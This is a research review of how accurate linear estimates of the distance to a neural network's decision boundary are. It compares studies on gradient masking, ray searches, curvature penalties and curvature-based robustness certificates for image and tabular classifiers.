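AutoAttack remains the standard tool. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the method behind RobustBench, the field's reference benchmark. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) presents it as a response to older recommendations to adapt attacks to the defence, use diverse attacks and verify that they have converged. AutoAttack's four attacks are diverse and check their own convergence, but they do not adapt to the defence, and adaptation is what mattered in the case of CrossMax.

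Papers proposing new defences often argue that their results are not due to masking. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that masking is unlikely to have inflated its results because AutoAttack includes the gradient-free Square Attack, and it reports accuracy at four budgets between 1/255 and 8/255. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) checks how accuracy changes with attack strength and whether attacks with full access to the network beat attacks that see only its outputs. These checks are useful, but Square Attack was also part of the suite that left the CrossMax defence with 61.8% accuracy.

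Some recent studies test the gradient itself. *Keep It Real* (2025) evaluates defences that compress an image to remove adversarial perturbations. For one of them, replacing the gradient with random noise left the attack about as effective, so the original gradient had given the attacker almost no useful information. The test is simple and needs no stronger attack, but it detects only gradients that are nearly useless. A gradient somewhat better than noise can still give a very inaccurate linear estimate.

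*DRIFT* (2025) compares the computed gradient with the actual change in the loss along ten random directions per image, using l2 steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. The two agreed closely, which is good evidence against a staircase or a faulty gradient calculation. The test would not detect saturation, because the gradient and the actual change would both be tiny. The steps are also very short: if pixel values run from 0 to 1, spreading a step of 0.01 over the roughly 150,000 values of an ImageNet image changes each one by about 1/150 of a brightness level. The test therefore confirms the gradient at the image but not its usefulness out to the boundary.

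## How far off the estimates are in trained networks

The most direct way to check a linear margin estimate is to find the boundary and measure the distance to it. Few researchers have done this in trained networks, and the two most thorough studies disagree about whether the estimate is too small or too large.

The estimate combines two errors:

estimate / margin = (estimate / ray distance) × (ray distance / margin)

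The ratio of the estimate to the ray distance depends on how the slope of the score changes along the gradient ray, and it can be above or below 1. The ratio of the ray distance to the margin depends on how well the gradient points towards the nearest boundary point, and it is never below 1. So if an estimate is smaller than the margin, the change in slope must be the cause, but if it is larger, either error could be.

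### Too small in one study and too large in another

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, trained a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers to tell ships from planes in CIFAR-10. Its inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients, which describe an image's coarse and fine detail, and its test accuracy was 84%. For each image, they used numerical optimization to look for the closest point where the two classes tie, which they call the closest flip point.

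The linear estimate was generally too small. For images less than 0.01 from the boundary, it was about half the distance to the closest flip point. For images farther away, it was sometimes too small by a factor of 20 or more. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude that the approximation can be unreliable in networks with nonlinear activation functions, and they list the large-margin loss of Elsayed and colleagues among the methods that depend on it.

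Mouton (2024) obtained a different result in a doctoral thesis, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*. The thesis uses 550 small image classifiers from a public competition on predicting test accuracy, whose organizers grouped them into families by architecture and dataset. For ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ten on CINIC-10, another collection of small photographs, Mouton compared the linear estimate, computed from logits, with a measured distance for 500 training images per network.

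For all ten CIFAR-10 networks, the average estimate was too large. For the CINIC-10 networks, it was only slightly off, too large for some and too small for others. Mouton also plotted individual images for one network from each family. The estimate was accurate for images very close to the boundary and less accurate for images farther away. Mouton attributes this to distant boundary points lying well outside the linear region around the image.

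The CINIC-10 networks take pixel values from 0 to 1 and the CIFAR-10 networks take standardized values, so margins in the two families differ by about a factor of ten. This difference in scale alone cannot explain why one family's estimates are better, because rescaling the input multiplies the estimate and the margin by the same number.

### Error along the ray

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also searched for the boundary along the gradient ray and found it, on average, only 1.06 times as far away as the closest flip point. Nearly all of the estimate's error therefore came from the slope. If an estimate is 20 times too small, the score must rise steeply at the image and then much more slowly on the way to the boundary. Constant curvature cannot produce this pattern, because a quadratic score that flattens out reaches the boundary within twice the estimated distance or not at all.

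Geiger, Jacot and colleagues found much smaller errors along the ray in ReLU networks with five hidden layers (supplement to *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, 2019). Each network had a single output, whose sign classified a handwritten digit as odd or even, and took as input the ten numbers that best summarize each MNIST image. For 200 test images, they followed the output along the gradient and compared the point where it reached zero with the linear prediction. The prediction was typically accurate even in a network with 938 parameters, and was more accurate in networks with 13,623 and 6.4 million.

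This agrees with the theorems on wide random networks, in which a short step barely changes the gradient. However, the test is easy because Geiger and colleagues used only images that a single network classified differently from the average of several networks trained from different random starting points. Such images lie between two boundaries that are close together, and Mouton's estimates were also accurate at short distances. The test also stops at the ray distance, so it would not reveal a nearer boundary in another direction.

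Brau and colleagues tested their theory of the ray distance on four image classifiers. They located the crossing for each rival class with bisection, which took about 17 evaluations per class, and again with Newton's method, whose first step is the linear estimate. Newton's method took about three evaluations and gave almost the same average distance (0.481 against 0.483 on CIFAR-10), so one or two corrections to the linear estimate were enough on a typical ray.

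Newton's method fails on some images because it can step over the nearest crossing and settle on a farther one. On CIFAR-10, it returned more than twice the true distance for at least one image within 0.005 of the boundary. Bisection, after a preliminary search for an early crossing, did not make an error that large for any image less than 0.17 from the boundary.

### When the ray misses the nearest boundary point

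Brau and colleagues measured how much longer the ray distance is than the margin. They approximated the margin by running three attacks on each image and keeping the shortest successful perturbation. The attacks were DeepFool; DDN, which repeatedly adjusts the perturbation's size over 1,000 steps; and a penalty method, which minimizes the perturbation's length plus a penalty for staying in the original class and uses 30,000 to 51,000 evaluations per image.

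The table shows the average distance each method found, divided by the average shortest distance. GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic signs.

| Network and dataset | Ray search | DeepFool | DDN | Penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.25 | 1.30 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| LeNet, Fashion-MNIST | 1.51 | 1.25 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 1.71 | 1.22 | 1.19 | 1.02 |
| MicronNet, GTSRB | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.05 |

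The ray search overshot by 25% to 71%, so even a perfect correction for the slope would leave the estimate well above the margin. The error was largest on CIFAR-10, which fits Gomes's measurements, in which the gradient of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network turned by about 70° on the way to the boundary. The averages include only converged searches on images fairly close to the boundary, and the error grew with distance, so the overshoot on a full test set is probably larger.

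The theorem of Brau and colleagues bounds the ray distance at about 1.46 times the margin for inputs close enough to the boundary, but it does not give a usable figure for how close that is in a real network. They estimated the figure from data as the smallest distance at which an image violated the bound. It was 0.59 for MNIST, 0.08 for Fashion-MNIST, 0.13 for CIFAR-10 and 0.58 for GTSRB. Only 11% to 16% of the images in the comparison were that close.

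For those images, dividing the ray distance by 1.46 gave a good lower bound on the margin. The bound exceeded the shortest known distance in at most 0.54% of cases. The threshold is empirical, however, and attacks succeeded on a few Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that it should have protected.

The ray was much more accurate in the experiments of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, with an average ratio of 1.06. Their network had only 200 inputs, compared with 784 for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10, so there may have been fewer directions in which a nearer boundary could lie. Even so, the angle between the gradient and the direction to the closest flip point tended to grow with distance. For 7% of the data, the ray left the range of valid images before it reached a boundary, although every closest flip point was a valid image.

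### How good the reference distances are

Any boundary point an algorithm finds is at least as far away as the nearest one, so every reference distance is an upper bound on the margin. A tighter bound would therefore increase Mouton's overestimates and reduce the underestimates of Yousefzadeh and O'Leary.

Even if the searches missed closer flip points, the underestimates would probably remain, because the flip points found would have to be 20 times too far away to eliminate them. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary started each search at the image itself and used three optimization packages and their own algorithm. These almost always converged to the same point, and interior-point algorithms found a closer one for fewer than 5% of images. They also searched over 200 coefficients, which is easier than searching over thousands of pixels.

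An attack that only has to stay within a distance budget is a poor reference for the distance to the decision boundary, because it can continue past the boundary. In one example from Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, minimizing the loss for the wrong class within a distance of 0.5 produced an adversarial example 0.494 from the image, while the closest flip point, which lies on the boundary, was 0.178 away.

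DeepFool is designed to find a short perturbation, but in the table above its average is 22% to 30% above the shortest known. It agreed with a slower method in the original experiments, but both could have missed nearer points. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the FAB attack, attributes the weakness to DeepFool having no mechanism for staying close to the original image. FAB projects both the current point and the original image onto the linearized boundary, then moves to a weighted average of the two projections. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) also analyses why the method can miss the shortest perturbation and builds on it to find shorter ones.

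Mouton changed DeepFool to measure margins. The modified algorithm takes only a fraction of each step, continues after the label changes, can step back after crossing the boundary, and keeps every pixel value in the valid range. In the comparison with the linear estimate, it ran for 100 iterations with quarter steps and kept the point where the two highest logits were closest. At that point, the two logits never differed by more than 0.0001.

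With any step shorter than the full one, this algorithm found nearer boundary points than constrained optimization did on the ten CIFAR-10 networks. In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) had run constrained optimization almost nine million times because they considered it the most precise method available. They also wrote, citing the experiments on ships and planes, that the linear approximation probably underestimates the distance considerably, but Mouton's later measurements do not support this as a general rule.

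Mouton restricted the reference search to valid images, which can only lengthen the distance. The linear estimate ignores this restriction, so the comparison tends to make the estimates look too small. Mouton still found that they were too large. For the CINIC-10 networks, however, the differences were small enough that a slightly better reference could reverse them.

### Ranking networks by their margins

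An inaccurate estimate can still be useful if its errors do not change how the networks rank. Mouton tested this on all 550 networks by checking whether those with larger average margins had higher test accuracy. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between margin and accuracy, averaged over eight families of networks. It is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if they are reversed and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In the second row, the distances are between activations in the first convolutional layer.

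| Where distance is measured | Linear estimate | DeepFool, full steps | DeepFool, quarter steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| First convolutional layer | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

Finding actual boundary points barely improved the ranking of networks. Taking shorter steps found closer points but made the ranking slightly worse. For the CIFAR-10 family, the correlation at the input was 0.03 with the linear estimate and −0.16 with quarter steps. In *Input margins can predict generalization too*, Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) had already chosen the linear estimate as their baseline because it ranked networks better than the iterative method.

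Mouton concludes that measurement error is not the main reason why margins sometimes fail to predict test accuracy. We can infer little from this about how accurate the estimate is. If the estimate were twice the true margin in every network, it would still rank the networks in the same order. And if the true margin has little to do with test accuracy, a more accurate estimate would not predict test accuracy any better.

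The direction of the search affected predictions of test accuracy more than its precision did. Mouton and colleagues improved the predictions by searching for the boundary only along the three to eight directions in which the training images vary most. The resulting distance is longer than the margin, so it can be a worse measure of robustness even though it predicts test accuracy better.

### Why the results conflict

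Both results are consistent with the signed-curvature criterion, which says that a linear step falls short if the score flattens on the way to the boundary and goes too far if it steepens. We need to explain why the score would flatten so much in one network but not in the others.

The choice of score does not explain the difference between the two results. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary computed their network's outputs with softmax, while Mouton used logits, but softmax makes the estimate larger. The factor is sinh(m)/m when the correct class leads by m logits, so for a lead of 2 logits, switching to logits would have made Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's estimate another 1.8 times smaller.

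A mixture of the two scores would give the observed error. Suppose the numerator is the difference between the two softmax probabilities, which equals tanh(m/2), and the denominator is the gradient of the logit difference. If the logits are linear, the estimate is then too small by a factor of

m / tanh(m/2)

This factor is 2 close to the boundary, about 5 for a lead of 5 logits and 20 for a lead of 20, much like the errors that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary report. They refer to the formula of Elsayed and colleagues without writing out their own version, so this is only a conjecture. The factor of 2 at distances below 0.01 is some evidence for it, because their network is smooth and a smooth score is almost linear over a short enough distance, so the estimate should approach the margin there.

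The activation function offers another explanation. Their units apply the error function, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The gradient depends most on the units that are in the steep part, and a step along the gradient pushes those units towards the flat part. For example, suppose the score difference along the ray is

−1 + 0.9 erf(10t) + 0.1t

The slope at the start is about 10.3, so the linear estimate is about 0.1. The S-shaped unit is fully saturated by a distance of 0.3, and the score difference reaches zero only at a distance of 1. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so it keeps contributing to the slope when the step pushes it upwards. Saturation could therefore cause large underestimates in networks with S-shaped units and smaller ones in ReLU networks, but none of these studies compared the two.

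Width probably matters less. Geiger and colleagues' estimates were good even in their smallest network, so a narrow network's score is not necessarily strongly curved. Distance from the boundary matters in all the studies, and each study sampled a different range.

Whether an image comes from the training set or the test set may also matter. Geiger and colleagues argue that a very wide ReLU network has a smooth output except at its training points. Their measurements are at test images, while Mouton's are at training images, where the gradient might be a poorer guide to the slope farther away.

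The image studies date from 2019 to 2024 and use networks no larger than a ResNet-32, so they give no direct evidence about larger models. Yueksel's 2026 experiments use tabular data.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Several of these explanations can be tested on existing networks. Recomputing Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's estimates with logits in both the numerator and the denominator would need no training. If the factor of 2 near the boundary disappeared, the formula was responsible for it. If the estimates became even smaller, that network's score really does flatten.

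Testing the activation function and the width requires new networks. An experimenter could train one architecture with ReLU, softplus and error-function units at several widths, using the same data, and record four distances for each training and test image:

- the linear estimate from logits
- the linear estimate from softmax probabilities
- the ray distance, from a fine search
- the shortest distance found by several attacks

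Dividing the estimate by the ray distance would isolate the effect of the slope, and dividing the ray distance by the shortest distance would isolate the effect of the direction. Both ratios need plotting against distance, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel in an average over near and far images.

The reference distances come from attacks and also need checking. Brau and colleagues prove that the line from an input to its nearest boundary point is parallel to the gradient at that boundary point. A reference point that fails this condition is not the nearest one, but a point that meets it may be the nearest only in its neighbourhood. On small MNIST networks, Singla and Feizi's method finds the exact margin for some inputs, and comparing the attack distances with those margins would show how far off the reference distances are.

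## When low curvature makes the estimate trustworthy

If curvature causes the error, training that lowers curvature should make the linear estimate more accurate, and Yueksel proves a bound that supports this in theory. Suppose that, in a region around the input, the Hessian norm of the score is at most L and the gradient's length is at least γ. The linear estimate d then differs from the distance to the nearest boundary by at most Ld²/(2γ), provided that a path along the gradient leads from the estimated point to the boundary without leaving the region. Relative to d, the error is at most Ld/(2γ), so if Ld/γ is 0.2, the error is at most 10%.

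The theorem does not give the sign of the error. Yueksel's recourse experiments record the linear estimate, the ray distance and an approximate nearest distance for the same inputs, so they test both the size and the sign of the error.

### Curvature and crossings in shallow networks

The main experiments use small networks with two hidden layers of softplus units. The datasets are COMPAS (records of criminal defendants, for predicting reoffending), German Credit, Adult (census records, for predicting income) and Fashion-MNIST images of pullovers and coats. Four training methods and five random seeds per dataset give 80 networks.

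For each network, Yueksel compared the share of rejected inputs whose linear step ends across the boundary with the share whose score has k ≥ 0, where k is the second derivative along the gradient. Across the networks, the two shares had a correlation of 0.985. Their average difference was 1.0 percentage point on COMPAS, 0.2 on German Credit, 3.1 on Adult and 8.2 on Fashion-MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, fewer steps crossed than the sign of k predicted, because the curvature often changed along the step. The shortfall was 17.5 percentage points after ordinary training. For individual inputs, the sign of k correctly predicted whether the step crossed the boundary for 94.7% of 24,189 inputs.

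A step that crosses the boundary is at least as long as the margin, so the share of steps that cross is a lower bound on the share of inputs whose margin the estimate overstates. In these networks, one extra derivative gives a good idea of how common overestimates are, and on Fashion-MNIST it errs on the side of predicting too many.

### Smaller errors on either side

Yueksel also compared three ways of constraining a network. The Hessian penalty is the random-vector estimate that led to CURE, applied to the score instead of the loss. Spectral normalization limits how much each layer can stretch its input, and the gradient penalty pushes the length of the input gradient towards 1. The table shows averages over ten networks. The nearest distances come from a search similar to Carlini and Wagner's attack, run on up to 128 inputs per network.

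| Dataset and training | Mean gap between estimate and nearest distance | Mean gap between estimate and ray distance | Steps that cross (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, ordinary | 0.054 | 0.070 | 73.6 |
| COMPAS, Hessian penalty | 0.012 | 0.011 | 90.9 |
| COMPAS, spectral normalization | 0.020 | 0.021 | 10.9 |
| COMPAS, gradient penalty | 0.011 | 0.014 | 31.7 |
| Adult, ordinary | 0.070 | 0.103 | 0.3 |
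| Adult, Hessian penalty | 0.014 | 0.014 | 43.6 |
| Adult, spectral normalization | 0.282 | 0.219 | 99.8 |
| Adult, gradient penalty | 0.465 | 0.183 | 90.5 |

The Hessian penalty reduced the mean gap to the nearest boundary more than fourfold on both datasets, but it also made overestimates more common. On COMPAS, the estimate overstated the distance for at least 91% of inputs with the penalty, compared with at least 74% after ordinary training, though the overestimates were usually smaller with the penalty.

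Spectral normalization also shrank the gap on COMPAS, but on average only 11% of its steps crossed the boundary. The share was between 0.3% and 3.6% in nine of the ten networks and 100% in the tenth. The estimates from those nine networks are nearly useless to a rejected applicant, despite their small error. For robustness, the same estimates mostly err on the side of caution, unless the boundary is closer in another direction.

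On Adult, spectral normalization had the opposite effect. Nearly every step crossed the boundary, and the gap to the nearest boundary was four times larger than after ordinary training. The same method can therefore make the estimate too small on one dataset and far too large on another. The gaps in the table are absolute distances, and training can move the boundary, so they do not measure relative error.

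### Pushing curvature in one direction

Yueksel tries to control the sign of k with an asymmetric penalty. It adds max(δ − k, 0)² to the loss, so it acts only when k is below a small positive target δ. In a separate COMPAS comparison, 99.5% of steps crossed the boundary with this penalty, compared with 86.5% with a Hessian penalty weighted towards inputs near the boundary. The estimate exceeded the ray distance by an average of 0.111 with the asymmetric penalty and 0.005 with the Hessian penalty. On Fashion-MNIST, 99.9% of steps crossed with the asymmetric penalty, and the mean excess was about four times that of the Hessian penalties.

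The estimate overstates the margin by at least the excess, so the asymmetric penalty makes the estimate worse for testing robustness. Some of the excess may come from a rescaling of the score.

Penalizing k² instead pushes the curvature along the ray towards zero from both sides, but it did not make the steps reliable. On COMPAS, with the same penalty weight, only 30% of steps crossed the boundary, compared with 74% after ordinary training. Results varied widely between networks. When k is close to zero, which side of the boundary the step lands on depends on how the curvature changes along the step, and the penalty does not control that.

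Correcting the estimate after training worked better than any of the penalties. The plain linear estimate exceeded the ray distance by an average of 0.041 over the 80 networks, and using k in the quadratic formula reduced the excess to 0.005. The corrected step was too short for 71% of inputs, and underestimating the distance is the safer error for robustness.

Yueksel also combined one extra evaluation of the score with conformal calibration, which uses held-out inputs to choose a safety allowance. The steps then crossed the boundary for 96% of inputs, with a mean excess of only 0.0016. A robustness test would need an allowance in the opposite direction, so that the corrected distance usually falls short of the crossing. Yueksel did not test this. Such an allowance would protect against overstating the distance along the ray, but not against overstating the margin.

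Any such allowance depends on the inputs used to choose it. When the rejected defendants in COMPAS were split into halves by number of prior offences, a fixed multiplier chosen on one half made every step cross the decision boundary in that half, but only 66% of steps in the other.

### Deep networks

The evidence from deep networks is much weaker. Yueksel trained residual networks with smooth activations to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-10 and tested 128 images per network. The table shows averages over three networks, with distances in standardized pixel units. The mean shortfall and the mean excess are averages over all images, so their sum is the mean size of the error along the ray.

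| Training | Steps that cross (%) | Mean shortfall | Mean excess | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.2 | 4.46 | 1.04 | 5.49 |
| Hessian penalty | 93.8 | 1.94 | 3.77 | 5.71 |
| Asymmetric penalty | 95.1 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 1.86 |

The Hessian penalty left the total error about the same but turned much of the shortfall into excess. Across ten networks per method, the mean excess was 4.64 with the Hessian penalty and 1.10 with ordinary training. As a measure of robustness, the estimate became worse in absolute terms after flattening, although the distances may also have grown. The shortfalls are also uncertain, because when the search finds no crossing, it records its limit of eight times the estimate as the distance.

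The asymmetric penalty had the smallest total error in the table, but its advantage in crossings did not hold over ten networks. There, 91.6% of its steps crossed, compared with 95.4% for the Hessian penalty, partly because one training run collapsed. These experiments did not test the effect of the sign of k, and Yueksel does not attribute the CIFAR-10 improvements to it.

In deep networks, k may be a poor guide because the curvature at the input can differ greatly from the curvature farther along the ray. For a ResNet-18 trained on CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, the share of inputs with k ≥ 0 and the share of steps that crossed the boundary differed by 35 percentage points. In the ordinary networks, the median estimated rate of change in curvature along the ray was 138, compared with 0.018 on COMPAS. At least 81% of inputs fell in the band where k alone does not determine the outcome.

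### Curvature certificates

CURE, LLR and Yueksel's penalties act only around training inputs, so they guarantee no distance at a new input. A guarantee needs a proven limit K on the curvature throughout a large enough ball around that input. The lower bound derived earlier then applies. Written as the linear estimate times a factor below 1, it is

(m/a) · 2/(1 + √(1 + 2Km/a²))

where m is the size of the score difference and a is the gradient's length.

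Singla and Feizi compute the curvature bound K from the network's weights alone, so it holds for every input. They also add K to the training loss. The table shows the effect on fully connected MNIST networks with sigmoid units, without adversarial training. The certified radius is the distance from an input within which the runner-up class cannot overtake the predicted class. The table gives its average over 150 correctly classified images.

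| Layers | Accuracy, ordinary (%) | Accuracy, with penalty (%) | Certified radius, ordinary | Certified radius, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.4 | 98.1 | 0.485 | 0.847 |
| 3 | 98.4 | 97.7 | 0.069 | 1.078 |
| 4 | 98.4 | 97.4 | 0.005 | 1.053 |

For ordinary networks, the curvature certificate becomes almost useless as depth increases. In the four-layer network, CROWN, a method that uses limits on slopes, certified an average radius of 0.195, about 43 times larger than the radius from the curvature certificate. The penalty reverses this and lowers accuracy by at most one point. The certificate improves partly because K becomes a tighter limit on the true curvature and partly because the curvature itself falls.

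The penalty also made exact answers more common. Singla and Feizi's method found the exact margin for 44%, 23% and 20% of test images in penalized networks with two, three and four layers, as noted earlier, but for only 2.2%, 0.1% and 0.01% without the penalty. This is direct evidence that low curvature, proven over the whole input space, makes the distance to a boundary easier to determine.

Singla and Feizi combined the penalty with adversarial examples from the same theory and certified 69.8%, 57.8% and 53.2% of MNIST images at an l2 radius of 1.58 for networks of three depths. The best competing methods, which propagate intervals of possible values through the layers, certified about 45% at each depth. In these experiments, Singla and Feizi used only the class with the second-highest logit. Another class can have a nearer boundary, so a complete guarantee would need the same calculation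 for every other class.

Entesari and colleagues extend curvature certificates to convolutional and residual networks. They also use a tighter K, found by comparing gradients only between the input and other points, instead of between every pair of points. Fixing one point can help a lot with tanh, for example, whose steepest slope is 1 but whose average slope between 2 and any other point is below 0.582.

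The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that a network classifies correctly with a guaranteed l2 radius of at least the stated size. CRM is an earlier training method that uses slope limits.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Radius 36/255 | Radius 72/255 | Radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary | 80.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
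| Convolutional, CRM | 58.6 | 36.3 | 18.4 | 7.4 |
| Convolutional, curvature penalty | 61.2 | 49.5 | 33.4 | 17.0 |
| Fully connected, ordinary | 61.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fully connected, CRM | 60.6 | 42.7 | 24.8 | 12.6 |
| Fully connected, curvature penalty | 62.1 | 52.1 | 40.8 | 29.2 |

The zeros mean that the limits are too loose to guarantee anything, and an attack may still fail on some images. The curvature penalty certifies more images than CRM at every radius, but the convolutional network loses 19 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training.

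The upper bound on the margin described earlier can also prove that adversarial examples exist. In one fully connected network with 56.2% clean accuracy, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.2% of images at a radius of 36/255. They also proved that 645 of the 10,000 test images had adversarial examples within that distance. The true adversarial accuracy is therefore between 47.2% and 49.7%. A PGD attack lowers the upper limit to 48.5%.

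Slope-based certificates also need a limit that holds over a region. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reviews networks whose layers keep the overall slope at or below a known L, so that the margin is at least the logit lead divided by L√2. An ordinary network may have a much larger lead but lose it over a much shorter distance. *Lipschitz Thinking* adds that the certificates stay close to zero unless training also enlarges the lead.

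Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, use the actual Hessian at the input and a proven limit M on how fast the Hessian changes. For a step of length r in any direction, the score difference is at most

−m + ar + λr²/2 + Mr³/6

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian at the input, or zero if that is negative. Take m = a = 1 and K = 1, which gives a guaranteed margin of 0.73. If λ is only 0.2 and M is 0.5, this formula guarantees 0.87. It is tighter than the K-based bound for steps up to 3(K − λ)/M, so it helps most when the boundary is close.

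Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on a drone controller with about 1,400 parameters. It reduced the number of subregions the verifier examined from 908,000 to 120,000 and cut the running time from 320 to 109 seconds. At a stricter tolerance, the running time hardly changed.

Scale is the main limit of all these certificates. The largest network that Entesari and colleagues test has 4 million parameters. No certified CIFAR-10 network in the table above reaches 63% clean accuracy, while an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches about 95%.

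### Flat regions on the wrong side

Low curvature at a point does not indicate that the prediction there is correct. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, conclude that flatness gives local but not global robustness. Their flatness concerns how little the loss changes when the last layer's weights change, so it is not input curvature. For a single input, their measure of sharpness is

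‖W‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where W is the last layer's weight matrix, φ is the vector of features entering that layer and pⱼ is the probability of class j. The sum is largest when the network is unsure and approaches zero when it is confident. With two classes, it is 0.5 at even odds and about 0.02 when one class has a probability of 0.99, whether or not that class is correct.

This flatness carries over to inputs through the features. If the feature layers have a limited slope, a small change to the input changes the features only slightly, and the logits change as if the last layer's weights had changed by a similar proportion. Walter and colleagues use this to bound how much the loss can rise near an input. Their bound contains a cubic term that does not depend on sharpness, so the guaranteed radius stays finite even when sharpness is zero. They do not present the bound as a tight guarantee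 for practical use.

To test the theory, they trained networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and then multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. Larger factors made the loss flatter around each image and reduced its rise along the path of a weak attack. With a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant for some distance and then rose abruptly. But if the logits are the weights times the features, this scaling, like the one in defensive distillation, changes neither the margins nor the linear estimate from logits. The wider flat region therefore comes from saturation of the loss, not a more distant boundary.

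Walter and colleagues also measured sharpness along a ten-step PGD attack. It rose to a peak, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept rising. They interpret the peak as the decision boundary and call the flat area beyond it the "Uncanny Valley", because the network there is confident and wrong.

A similar pattern should hold for the input curvature of the loss within a linear region of a ReLU network, because the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ in the loss's input Hessian also vanishes as one probability approaches 1. Walter and colleagues derive the same pattern layer by layer, but they note that it fails for transformers, where attention adds curvature. The derivation also does not cover the creases between linear regions. The Hessian of the logits does not contain this factor, so their result is a strong reason to distrust low loss curvature but a much weaker reason to distrust low logit curvature.

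### Conditions for trusting the estimate

The theory and experiments support trusting a linear margin estimate when five conditions hold together:

1. The curvature is small compared with the gradient divided by the margin. Since the margin is unknown, an evaluator has to put the estimate d in its place and check that Kd/a is well below 1. A small Hessian alone is not enough, because it may only reflect the scale of the score.

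2. The curvature stays small all the way to the boundary. The Hessian at the input cannot establish this in a ReLU network or in a deep smooth network such as the one trained on CelebA. Gradients measured at several distances up to d, and slightly beyond it, are better evidence.

3. The curvature is small in the directions that matter. Low curvature along the gradient is not enough, because a nearer boundary may lie in another direction. The evaluator also needs the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, or of its finite-step version.

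4. The evaluator states which score the estimate uses and measures curvature on the same score. Logits are the safer choice, because a flat loss or a flat probability can simply mean that the network is confident.

5. Someone has confirmed the crossing. A search along the ray can do this, and the crossing it finds is an upper limit on the margin, which strong attacks can lower further. If the gradient may be masked, the evaluator also needs attacks that do not rely on it. Only a certificate that covers every direction and every rival class gives a lower limit.
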